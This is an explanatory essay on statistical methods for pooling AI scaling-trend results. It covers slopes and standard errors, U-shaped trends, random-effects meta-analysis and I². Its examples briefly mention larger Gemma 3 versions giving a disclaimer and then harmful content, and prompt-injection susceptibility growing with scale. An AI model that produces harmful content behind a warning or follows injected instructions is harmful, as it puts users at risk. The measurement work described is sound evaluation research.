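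An AI model that guesses on a two-choice task scores about 50% whatever its size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Pythia with 14 million to 410 million parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. On four of them, every size did no better than chance. A line through such scores has a slope near zero and, because the scores barely vary, often a small standard error. In a pooled analysis, this slope would count as precise evidence that scale makes no difference, when in fact the models were too small for the task. The analyst should set a rule for such tasks before seeing the slopes, for example by leaving out sizes that score at chance.

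Prompt Injection's results are given only as a loss, so they need to be converted. On PaLM the loss was 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7. If this is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the right response, a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%. The analyst can convert those probabilities to log-odds. But they measure how likely the AI model was to give the right response, while accuracy measures how often the model gave the right response the highest probability, so it may be better to analyse such a task separately.

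### A worked slope from Gemma 3

The Gemma 3 results on harmful prompts are a good worked example because the trend is steep and there is little data. Deniz and colleagues generated the prompts from a database of documented AI incidents and earlier collections of attacks, and kept 1,768. A second AI model judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses and its log-odds.

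| Parameters (billions) | log₁₀ of parameters in billions | Unsafe responses | Log-odds of an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.2% | −2.72 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 8.6% | −2.36 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 15.6% | −1.69 |
| 27 | 1.43 | 14.5% | −1.77 |

Writing x for the second column and y for the last, the slope of the least-squares line is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The numerator is 0.863 and the denominator is 1.154, so b is about 0.75. A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with e^0.75, or about 2.1, times the odds of an unsafe response. With the sign set so that positive means safer, the slope is −0.75.

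The standard error comes from the distances between the points and the line. If eᵢ is the distance for AI model i, and k is the number of AI models,

s² = Σeᵢ² / (k − 2)

SE = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The distances here are 0.00, −0.10, 0.22 and −0.13, which give s = 0.19 and a standard error of 0.18. Fitting a line to four AI models leaves only two degrees of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the slope, compared with about two if there were many models. The interval for the slope in the log-odds of an unsafe response runs from −0.03 to 1.52. The data suggest a substantial decline in safety but are also just compatible with no trend.

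Deniz and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the decline. In responses to a separate set of harmful prompts, they often found that the larger version gave an ethical warning and then the full harmful content. For example, when asked how to exploit a colleague's fear of letting the team down, the 27-billion-parameter version gave a strong disclaimer and then conversation scripts, while the 1-billion-parameter version refused.

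Their figures have some unexplained inconsistencies. They list the 27-billion version as 13.5% safe under the main judge in a comparison of two judges, but 85.5% safe elsewhere. Several other models also score much lower in that comparison than in the main results. The percentages for each kind of harm suggest that Gemma 3 was tested on a different set of prompts from the other models. Its rate of 11.86% for cyber threats fits 14 prompts out of 118, whereas the other families' rates fit a total of 151. All four Gemma versions appear to share the smaller totals, so the comparison within the family may still be valid, but the absolute rates should be treated with some caution.

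### Two standard errors for one slope

An analyst could also calculate a standard error from the number of prompts. The variance of a log-odds based on n independent responses is about

1 / (n · p · (1 − p))

With 1,768 prompts, the four log-odds in the table have standard errors between 0.07 and 0.10. Propagating these errors to the slope gives a standard error of 0.08, less than half of 0.18, and a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.90. The interval is well away from zero, so the decline is clear by this calculation.

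The two calculations disagree because the points scatter around the line nearly three times as widely as they would if the choice of prompts were the only source of error. With a million prompts, the error from prompts would almost vanish, but the 12-billion version would probably still lie above the line and the 4-billion version below it, because of how Google trained each version or because the true trend isn't straight. Both standard errors are correct, but one measures only the error from the choice of prompts, while the other also includes these departures from the line.

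| Question | Source of error that matters |
|---|---|
| Do these four versions differ on prompts of this kind? | The number of prompts |
| How well do these four versions establish a straight-line trend in the family? | The scatter of the AI models around the line |
| Does the trend hold in other developers' families? | The differences between families' slopes |

Most people who ask how safety changes with scale have the second or third question in mind, which can't be answered from the number of prompts. Even for the first question, 0.08 is only approximate. All four versions answered the same prompts, so some of the error cancels out. But 938 of the 1,768 prompts are reworded variants of others, so the set contains less independent evidence than 1,768 unrelated prompts would.

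The scatter-based standard error also has a serious weakness: four points give a poor estimate of scatter. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard error runs from about half of the estimate to about six times it. When the slopes are pooled, a task whose four points happen to lie almost exactly on a line would dominate the average by luck. An analyst can reduce the problem by testing more AI models, or by estimating one typical amount of scatter from all the tasks together. At the least, no task should have a smaller standard error than its number of questions allows.

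### Rank correlations and other measures

Deniz and colleagues compared their new prompts with a leaderboard of nine fixed safety tests, on which Gemma 3 scored 93.3%, 92.5%, 92.4% and 92.2% from the smallest version to the largest. Different measures of the trend give quite different impressions of the two sets of results.

| Measure, with positive meaning safer | New prompts | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
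| Change from 1 to 27 billion parameters | −8.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Slope in points per tenfold increase in parameters | −6.8 | −0.7 |
| Slope in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters | −0.75 | −0.11 |
| Rank correlation between size and safety | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it measures how consistently they fall, not how far. This makes the decline of about one point look stronger than the decline of eight. The measure is also very coarse with four AI models. Even a perfect ordering has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, since 2 of the 24 possible orders are perfect. A rank correlation avoids infinite log-odds and can help when the scores are on an unfamiliar scale, but it isn't a substitute for a slope.

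A ceiling effect, the explanation Deniz and colleagues give, can't fully explain why scores declined less on the fixed tests. The smallest version started at 93.3% on the fixed tests and 93.8% on the new prompts, so it had about the same room to fall on both, and the slope in log-odds is also much flatter on the fixed tests. A more likely reason is that two of the leaderboard's nine tests check the wording of the output for harmful language. Deniz and colleagues found that, across all the AI models in the study, scores on those two tests tended to move in the opposite direction to safety on the new prompts. Transforming the average score can't correct this, because the average combines tests that measure different things.

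A chance-corrected score is another common choice:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting accuracy for chance puts guessing at 0 and perfection at 1, which helps when some tasks have two answer choices and others four. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 on a two-choice task and 0.67 on a four-choice one. But the correction only shifts and stretches the accuracy scale, so scores still have a ceiling. It also gives negative values when an AI model does worse than chance, as often happens under inverse scaling. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.0% on NeQA, the two-choice task with an added "not", for a corrected score of −0.42. Negative scores have no log-odds. For a mixed set of tasks, log-odds of the raw accuracy are usually the most practical choice, provided the analyst reports how many scores lie near chance, 0% or 100%.

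### Variation between training runs

Some of the scatter around a line comes from luck in training. A number called the seed determines an AI model's random initial parameters and the order of its training text, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Most scaling studies have only one training run for each size, so researchers cannot distinguish an unlucky run from an effect of size.

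Variation between training runs can exceed the error from the choice of benchmark questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same further training of a language model with different seeds. The choice of questions on a 1,000-question benchmark implied a margin of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The differences remained substantial when the order of the training data was fixed and only the initial parameters varied.

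Other experiments found much less variation between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs with 3 billion parameters. These scores are averages over many tasks, however, so ups and downs on single tasks partly cancel. Van der Wal and colleagues looked at single tasks, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Accuracy was mostly stable, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters that had also shown sudden jumps in loss during training. Yet runs with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual answers. On current evidence, we can't safely assume that runs vary little on any particular task, especially one chosen because AI models behave oddly on it.

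### Performance that falls and then recovers

Fitting a single slope also assumes that performance moves in one direction as models grow, but PaLM's performance fell and then rose on six Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. That count of U-shaped tasks comes from the final version of Wei and colleagues' paper, which labels four other tasks as inverse scaling. Earlier versions gave different counts, and the first used modified prompts.

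| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |
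| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Improving |

On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy more than halved and then rose far above its starting point. A straight line through the log-odds has a slope of 0.85 per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 0.61. The large standard error is a sign that the line fits badly. The trend is clearly U-shaped, which a straight line cannot represent, but someone who saw only the slope and standard error would conclude that the trend was uncertain.

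On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest version still scored below the smallest, so a U-shaped trend doesn't imply a full recovery. The labels also involve some judgement. Prompt Injection counts as inverse although its loss rose from 0.3 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7. McKenzie and colleagues thought that susceptibility to prompt injection was likely to keep getting worse with scale, and one partial recovery isn't enough to show whether they were right.

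Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with a U-shaped trend contains an easier distractor task. In Memo Trap, the distractor is to recite a famous quotation, and the true task is to change its last word. Small AI models can do neither, medium ones do the distractor task, and large ones do the true task. Wei and colleagues call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it, but they found that adding one worked example to the prompt turned all four inverse trends into U-shaped or flat ones. A slope therefore depends on the prompt as well as the task, and an analyst should not combine slopes from different prompts as if only the task mattered.

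### The two skills behind NeQA

Negation is the case where researchers have measured the parts separately. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) split NeQA into two skills, answering ordinary questions and noticing the negation, and tested four families of AI models with three kinds of prompt. In GPT-3 and a version with further training, question answering improved roughly in a straight line with scale, while noticing the negation stayed low and then rose steeply, along an S-shaped curve.

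A simplified formula shows how two improving skills can produce a decline. Let q be the accuracy on the original questions and u the share of negated questions on which the AI model notices the "not". With two answer choices, an AI model that misses the "not" gives the answer to the original question, which is wrong whenever it would have been right before. So

accuracy on negated questions = u · q + (1 − u) · (1 − q)

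Suppose a small AI model has q = 0.6 and u = 0, meaning it always ignores negation. It scores 40%. A medium model with q = 0.8 and u = 0.1 scores 26%, because it can answer more of the questions without negation correctly but still ignores nearly every "not". A large model with q = 0.9 and u = 0.9 scores 82%. These invented numbers illustrate the pattern Zhang and colleagues describe. The trend is inverse in a family with only small and medium sizes, and positive in a family where even the smallest model processes negation correctly.

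Better prompts made the steep rise come earlier. GPT-3 showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, a U shape with a hint, and steady improvement with worked examples that included reasoning. The formula may also explain why Michaelov and Bergen found no clear effect of model size on NeQA accuracy in Pythia. When q is close to 50%, so is 1 − q, and accuracy stays near 50% whether or not the "not" affects the model's answers.

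The evidence for this account is good but somewhat selective. Zhang and colleagues wanted the trends to be easy to see, so they drew their 100 test questions from a set whose original versions, without negation, already showed clear improvement with scale. This choice favors data in which the first skill improves. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% also has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

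### U shapes that come from failed runs

A U-shaped average can also arise when no individual skill gets worse. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small AI models to count upwards in sequences of up to 30 numbers, using 250 seeds at each size, and tested them on sequences of 60. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to count beyond the training length and one that had not. As the network widened, average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of successful runs (those above 50% accuracy) changed. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout.

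Suppose that at three increasing sizes, 60%, 30% and 90% of runs succeed, successful runs have accuracies of 80%, 85% and 95%, and failed runs always score 5%. The average accuracies are then 50%, 29% and 86%. A researcher with one run per size would not see these averages or the success rates. Depending on luck, the three scores might be 80%, 85% and 95%; 80%, 5% and 95%; or 5%, 85% and 95%.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. They also found two groups after resetting the last layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and retraining it with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news text and exam questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, treated the same way, consistently scored around chance or better. These results show that a U-shaped curve through four single runs is weak evidence about the typical effect of model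 size. Because the experiments used toy tasks and partly reset models, they cannot show how often large commercial models vary in this way.

### What to report when a line does not fit

Plotting each task's results is the first safeguard, because the slope and standard error can look ordinary even when a line clearly doesn't fit the data. After that, the analyst has three reasonable options.

One way to handle a curved trend is to add a quadratic term, which makes the statistical model y = a + bx + cx². A positive c means the curve bends upwards. For PaLM on Hindsight Neglect, c is 1.03, which fits the visible U. But four points leave only one degree of freedom, and the 95% interval for c runs from −1.6 to 3.6. A quadratic term needs more model sizes than most model families have. It also replaces one number per task with two, and b then depends on where x is zero, so pooling becomes harder.

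Another option is to fit a separate slope to each range of scale. On Hindsight Neglect, the slope per tenfold increase in parameters is −1.4 between 1 and 8 billion parameters and 1.9 between 8 and 540 billion. Separate slopes are easy to understand, and the upper range is likely to matter more to someone interested in current AI models. However, an analyst who chooses the dividing point after looking at the data could put it at each task's lowest score and find a recovery on nearly every task. Fixing one dividing point for all tasks in advance avoids this.

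The simplest option is a contrast between two stated model sizes. The analyst subtracts the log-odds at the smaller size from the log-odds at the larger and divides by the difference in log₁₀ scale. The choice of sizes can change the sign of the slope. On Memo Trap, the slope per tenfold increase in parameters is −0.21 between 1 and 540 billion and 0.16 between 8 and 540 billion, and both correctly describe the same results. A contrast is useful to someone deciding whether to replace one AI model with another, but it depends entirely on two training runs. Unless there are repeated runs, its standard error can reflect only the number of questions.

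The method should be the same for every task in the pool. Using a line for the tasks it fits well and the upper half of the curve for the others would bias the average towards improvement.

### Eight invented tasks

Later sections use invented results from eight tasks, labelled A to H. In this example, a researcher has tested a range of AI models on each task and fitted a line to the results. Each slope is the change in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters, so a positive slope means that larger models do better. The standard errors include the scatter of the models around each line. For now, errors on different tasks are treated as independent, although testing the same models on several tasks would make them correlated. Tasks F, G and H contain a misleading cue, such as a famous phrase that the model is told to change.

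| Task | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval | Misleading cue | Result by significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | No | Better |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 | No | Better |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.60 | No | Better |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.69 | No | Unclear |
| E | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.29 to 0.49 | No | Unclear |
| F | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.59 to 0.19 | Yes | Unclear |
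| G | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.60 to −0.20 | Yes | Worse |
| H | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.89 to −0.11 | Yes | Worse |

The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the slope, as if each line were fitted to results from many AI models. If accuracy on a task starts at 50%, a tenfold increase in parameters takes it to about 65% when the slope is 0.60 and to about 38% when the slope is −0.50.

Counting by significance, three tasks improve, two get worse and three are unclear. Counting by sign, five improve and three get worse, and the sign test has a p-value of 0.73. Task D's slope is only 0.10 below task C's, but D counts as unclear because its standard error is twice as large.

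## Estimating the average trend with a random-effects model

An analyst who assumes that all eight invented tasks have the same true slope can conclude that performance clearly improves with scale on average. Without that assumption, even the direction of the average trend is uncertain.

### One true slope or many

The common-effect model, which many authors call the fixed-effect model, assumes a single true slope:

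yᵢ = μ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the estimated slope on task i, μ is the true slope that all tasks share, and eᵢ is chance error with variance SEᵢ². Any difference between the estimates is therefore due to chance.

The random-effects model adds a deviation for each task:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The deviation uᵢ is the difference between task i's true slope and the overall mean μ. The deviations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², so an estimated slope has a total variance of SEᵢ² + τ². Since μ is the mean of many true slopes, no single task's true slope has to equal it. If τ² is zero, the two statistical models are identical.

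Scaling tasks almost certainly differ in their true slopes, and the common-effect model gives misleading results when they do. Hunter and Schmidt (2000), in *Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Meta-Analysis Models*, calculated how often the model's significance test would find a nonzero average correlation when the true average was zero. The rate should be 5%, but when the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.25, it was 22% for studies with an average of 25 participants and 46% for studies with an average of 100. Larger studies made the problem worse because they reduce chance error but not the real differences between studies. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions, so the common-effect model is especially risky for them.

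Some analysts test for differences among the studies and use the random-effects model only if the test is significant. Deeks and colleagues advise against ever choosing a model this way. The test has low power when there are few studies, so it often misses real differences.

### Calculating Q and τ²

The common-effect model weights each task by 1/SE², so a task with a standard error of 0.10 gets a weight of 100 and one with a standard error of 0.20 gets 25. In the eight-task example, the weights add up to 500 and the weighted slopes to 102.5. The pooled slope is 102.5/500 = 0.205, with a standard error of 1/√500 = 0.045 and a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.29. The estimate is 4.6 standard errors above zero, which looks like decisive evidence of improvement.

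Cochran's Q measures whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain:

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − m)²

where m is the common-effect mean and wᵢ is the common-effect weight. Each term is the squared distance between a task's slope and the mean, measured in that task's standard errors. If all k tasks share one true slope, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and averages k − 1, which is 7 here. The actual value is 81.7, and the probability of so large a value by chance is less than one in a trillion. Task G contributes 36.6 of the total because its slope is both precise and far from the mean.

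The simplest estimate of τ² comes from the excess of Q over its expected value. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published it in 1986. If the true slopes vary, the expected value of Q is

(k − 1) + τ²C, with C = Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ

Replacing the expected value with the observed one and solving for τ² gives

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / C

The analyst sets the estimate of τ² to zero if it is negative. In the example, C is 500 − 42,500/500 = 415, so τ² is 74.7/415 = 0.180 and τ is 0.42.

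The random-effects weights are 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). They come to 5.26 for the precise tasks and 4.54 for the imprecise ones.

| Task | Slope | Share of common-effect weight | Contribution to Q | Share of random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20% | 15.6 | 13.4% |
| B | 0.50 | 20% | 8.7 | 13.4% |
| C | 0.40 | 20% | 3.8 | 13.4% |
| D | 0.30 | 5% | 0.2 | 11.6% |
| E | 0.10 | 5% | 0.3 | 11.6% |
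| F | −0.20 | 5% | 4.1 | 11.6% |
| G | −0.40 | 20% | 36.6 | 13.4% |
| H | −0.50 | 5% | 12.4 | 11.6% |

With the new weights, the pooled slope is 0.11 and its standard error is 0.16. The 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with average improvement, average decline or no average trend.

### Why the precision collapses

The standard error more than triples on the same data because the random-effects model treats the eight tasks as a sample of the tasks that someone might have tested. The slopes differ so much that eight tasks give only a rough estimate of the average across all those possible tasks. Another eight could easily include one more declining task or one fewer.

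Only more tasks can substantially reduce the standard error of the mean. More questions or more AI models would make each slope estimate more precise, but even if the researcher knew all eight true slopes exactly, the standard error would still be τ/√8, or 0.15. If the mean and spread stayed the same, it would take about 60 tasks for the 95% interval to exclude zero. A researcher with a fixed budget who wants to know the average trend should therefore usually test more tasks, even if each one is shorter.

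### Better estimates of τ²

The DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² needs only one pass through the data, which made it popular when computing was harder. It uses the common-effect weights, even though a positive τ² means those weights are wrong. Two common alternatives use the random-effects weights and repeat the calculation until the estimate stops changing.

The Paule–Mandel method looks for the τ² at which Q, recalculated with random-effects weights, equals k − 1. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) looks for the τ² that makes the observed spread of slopes most probable, with an allowance for the fact that the mean comes from the same data. Without this allowance the estimate tends to be too small, for the same reason that statisticians divide by n − 1 when they calculate a sample variance. The REML estimate satisfies

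τ² = Σwᵢ²((yᵢ − μ)² − SEᵢ²) / Σwᵢ² + 1 / Σwᵢ

The weights and mean on the right depend on τ², so software starts with a guess and updates it. In the example, a starting value of 0.180 becomes 0.162 and then settles at 0.160. The Paule–Mandel estimate is 0.156. The pooled slope is 0.11 with all three methods.

*Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis* (2015) reviewed 16 estimators and favoured Paule–Mandel generally and REML for continuous outcomes. Slopes are continuous, so either is reasonable here. Deeks and colleagues cite a large 2019 simulation study that recommended REML but found no method best in every situation. They also report that the choice of estimator can change the estimated spread considerably but seldom changes the mean much. REML is now the default in Cochrane's software.

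### Confidence intervals when there are few tasks

The choice of confidence interval often matters more. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean treats τ² as if the analyst knew it, but an estimate from eight tasks is very uncertain. Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp proposed a correction, as did Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman independently. It first calculates

q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² / (k − 1)

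with the random-effects weights. It then multiplies the standard error by √q and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the eight tasks, q is 0.88, the standard error falls slightly to 0.150, and the multiplier rises to 2.36. The interval is −0.24 to 0.47. Using REML instead of DerSimonian–Laird gives the same interval to two decimal places.

Stevens (2026), in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects*, simulated 160,000 meta-analyses for each of several numbers of studies and values of τ². The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true mean when there were eight studies.

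| True τ² | Common effect | DerSimonian–Laird, normal interval | REML, normal interval | Hartung–Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | 75.8% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.10 | 64.7% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| 0.15 | 57.4% | 88.9% | 88.7% | 94.3% |

Replacing DerSimonian–Laird with REML makes almost no difference to the normal interval, but the Hartung–Knapp correction removes most of the error. With 35 studies, the normal intervals contained the mean about 93% to 94% of the time when true effects differed, so the correction matters less in large collections. Two other simulation studies, *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) and *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026), also found that Hartung–Knapp intervals contained the mean close to 95% of the time, though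 the second found rates slightly below that in some settings with very few studies.

The Hartung–Knapp correction is less reliable when studies differ greatly in precision. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated sets of trials in which some were ten times larger than others. With five trials, real differences among them and no average effect, the standard method gave false positives in 5.7% to 14.7% of cases, depending on the mixture of sizes and the amount of variation. With the correction, the rate was 4.7% to 9.9%, and it was highest when one trial was much larger than the rest. They also reanalysed 689 Cochrane meta-analyses. Of the 315 that were significant with the standard method, 79 were not significant with the correction.

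By chance, q can also be very small, which makes the interval too short. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend a modified version that replaces q with 1 whenever it is lower. They illustrate it with three studies of a genetic variant in juvenile arthritis, where q was 0.31. The normal and Hartung–Knapp intervals both excluded zero, but the modified interval included it. In the eight-task example, the modified interval is −0.26 to 0.49, a little wider than the unmodified one. The modification lowers power, and with two or three studies it can be extremely conservative.

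Very small collections have no good solution. For two studies the t multiplier is 12.71, and Deeks and colleagues show that the resulting interval can be too wide to be useful. For two or three studies they suggest comparing the normal interval, which is probably too narrow, with the corrected one, which may be too wide. They also warn that the ordinary correction can give too narrow an interval when the estimate of τ² is zero. *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) accepts the correction as a suitable replacement for the standard method but recommends reporting the standard random-effects result beside it. This seems sensible for scaling studies too, with the modified version as the main result if standard errors vary widely.

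Researchers have begun to use these methods in AI evaluation. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) measured how examples in a prompt affect accuracy on scientific problems and treated each task as a study in a DerSimonian–Laird analysis. In geoscience, accuracy rose by an average of 13.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 25.2. With the same standard error, a t multiplier would widen this interval to include zero if the analysis had fewer than about 17 tasks. The evidence for improvement in geoscience is therefore weaker than the p-value of 0.033 suggests. In economics, accuracy fell by an average of 12.8 points, with an interval from −19.0 to −6.6, and this result is much less sensitive to the choice of multiplier.

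### The dispute over weights

Random-effects weights become nearly equal when τ² is large compared with the squared standard errors. Task H's share of the weight rises from 5% to 11.6%, although its standard error is unchanged. Critics object that this gives imprecise results too much influence. The objection is most serious if small studies are also more biased, for example because researchers publish them only when the results are striking. Deeks and colleagues agree that a random-effects analysis worsens the effect of such a bias.

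*Neither fixed nor random* (Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2015) proposed an alternative called unrestricted weighted least squares. It keeps the common-effect weights, and therefore the common-effect mean, but multiplies the standard error by √(Q/(k − 1)). In the eight-task example this factor is 3.42, so the standard error becomes 0.153, while the pooled slope stays at 0.205. The interval with a t multiplier is −0.16 to 0.57, which is about as wide as the Hartung–Knapp interval but has a higher centre. The widths are similar because the Hartung–Knapp correction can also be derived from weighted least squares, with random-effects weights, as *A new justification of the Hartung-Knapp method for random-effects meta-analysis* shows.

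Supporters of unrestricted weighted least squares have two main kinds of evidence. Stanley, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023), in *Unrestricted weighted least squares represent medical research better than random effects*, compared how well the two approaches described 67,308 Cochrane meta-analyses. They used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for extra parameters, and estimated a 79.4% chance that a randomly chosen review would favour unrestricted weighted least squares. *Beyond Random Effects* found across dozens of meta-analyses that small studies tend to have more variable true effects as well as more chance error. The random-effects model assumes that the spread of true effects is unrelated to the standard errors. In simulations where this assumption failed to the extent seen in those data, unrestricted weighted least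 squares did better.

In *Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?*, Hong and Reed (2026) challenged the Cochrane comparison. They simulated 108,000 sets of results resembling the Cochrane data, so they knew which statistical model had produced each set. When the random-effects model had produced the results, the two criteria identified it only about 9% of the time. Half of the Cochrane meta-analyses have five results or fewer, too few for the criteria to work well. The two approaches had almost identical bias and typical error, but the random-effects intervals contained the true mean 93.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the alternative.

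Hong and Reed's criticism of the information criteria is convincing, but the low coverage of 85.6% is probably due more to the multiplier of 1.96 than to the weights. Even when the data came from the statistical model behind unrestricted weighted least squares, the method's intervals contained the true mean only 87.0% of the time. In theory, intervals of 1.96 standard errors should contain it about 81%, 88% and 92% of the time with 3, 5 and 10 results, the sizes Hong and Reed simulated, for an average of 87%. Using a multiplier from the t distribution would probably remove most of the shortfall. Their simulations also left out selective publication and extra variation among small studies, the conditions in which supporters of unrestricted weighted least squares expect it to help most.

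For scaling results, the better argument for random-effects weights is that the number of examples in a task usually has little to do with its importance. The eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks have 37,524 examples in total, and 20,897 of them are about rounding to significant figures. If tasks were weighted by their number of examples, that one task would make up 56% of the average. Few people would want a general conclusion about AI models to depend so heavily on rounding. However, the critics' objection is reasonable if tasks with few examples are more likely to be in the collection because their results are striking.

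Calculating both means is a useful check. In the eight-task example, they differ because the four precise slopes average 0.28 and the four imprecise ones average −0.08. With only eight tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance, but in a larger collection the analyst should find out why the precise and imprecise tasks differ.

### What the average refers to

The random-effects mean is the average of a distribution of true slopes, but nobody draws benchmark tasks at random from all possible tasks. Deeks and colleagues describe the distribution as a way to represent our ignorance of why effects differ, not as a literal sampling process, and add that its assumed normal shape is difficult to verify. Inference to other tasks therefore depends on a judgement, which no calculation can supply, that they are similar to the ones in the collection.

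An analyst can avoid this assumption by asking only about the tasks studied. The common-effect result of 0.205 is then a valid estimate of a weighted average of the eight true slopes, and its standard error of 0.045 is correct. Stevens objects that the meaning of such an average depends on the data. In his example, two trials of a drug for fatigue in cancer patients had weights of 43% and 57% for fatigue but 16% and 84% for side effects, so the two averages described different mixtures of patients. In a scaling study, adding questions to task H would change the meaning of the average even if no true slope changed.

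Setting the weights in advance solves this problem. With equal weights, the average slope on the eight tasks is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.056 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.21. So the evidence of average improvement is not decisive even for these eight tasks alone. The common-effect result looked decisive partly because three of the four tasks with precise estimates happened to have large positive slopes.

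Hunter and Schmidt think that researchers are hardly ever interested only in the studies they have, because scientists want general conclusions. This is usually true of scaling research, but a developer who must pass a fixed set of safety tests may care about exactly those tests. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) pools results from three tasks with REML and the modified Hartung–Knapp method, and limits the summary to those three. The limit is prudent because three tasks are very weak evidence about any others. But an analyst who wants only the average of three particular tasks could use an equal-weight mean without estimating τ².

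The average can also mislead when some true slopes are negative. Deeks and colleagues warn that quoting an average may be misleading if results vary considerably, "particularly if there is inconsistency in the direction of effect", and they list doing no meta-analysis as an option. In the study of examples in prompts, the average change in accuracy for chemistry was −5.3 percentage points and was not significant (p = 0.24), because the examples helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that examples make little difference in chemistry. *DEPART* (2026), a study of AI models in 54 languages, reports that splitting a language's words into more pieces had opposing effects in different models, which a single pooled slope averaged towards zero.

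There is still a good case for reporting the average. As McKenzie and Brennan point out, the argument that studies are too diverse to combine applies equally to the alternatives, including vote counting. An analyst who refuses to calculate an average will often write that most tasks improved, which is a less informative summary of the same results. The average is also useful to someone who uses one AI model for many kinds of work and can accept losses on some tasks in return for gains on others. It is much less useful to someone who needs every task to stay above a minimum standard.

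Anyone who reports the mean should also say which mixture of tasks it describes. The simple average slope is −0.37 on the three invented tasks with a misleading cue and 0.38 on the other five. If one task in twenty had such a cue, the average would be about 0.34, and if half did, it would be close to zero.

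## Describing how much the tasks differ

For the eight invented tasks, the estimate of τ is nearly four times the average slope, so the true slopes probably lie on both sides of zero. Published meta-analyses often report I² alongside τ or in place of it. I² does not measure how much the effects differ, though many readers think it does.

### A percentage of the observed variation

Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson proposed I² in 2002. It compares Q with k − 1, the average value of Q when all k tasks share one true slope:

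I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Analysts set I² to zero if it is negative. In the eight-task example, Q is 81.7, so I² is (81.7 − 7)/81.7, or 91%. Roughly 91% of the variation among the estimated slopes comes from differences between the true slopes, and the rest comes from chance error.

A second formula gives the same result:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s² is a typical squared standard error, which is 0.017 for the eight tasks. I² therefore depends on the precision of the tests as well as on the differences between tasks. If τ² stays at 0.18, meaning the true slopes remain equally spread out, I² is about 50% when every standard error is 0.42, 82% when it is 0.20, and 99% when it is 0.05.

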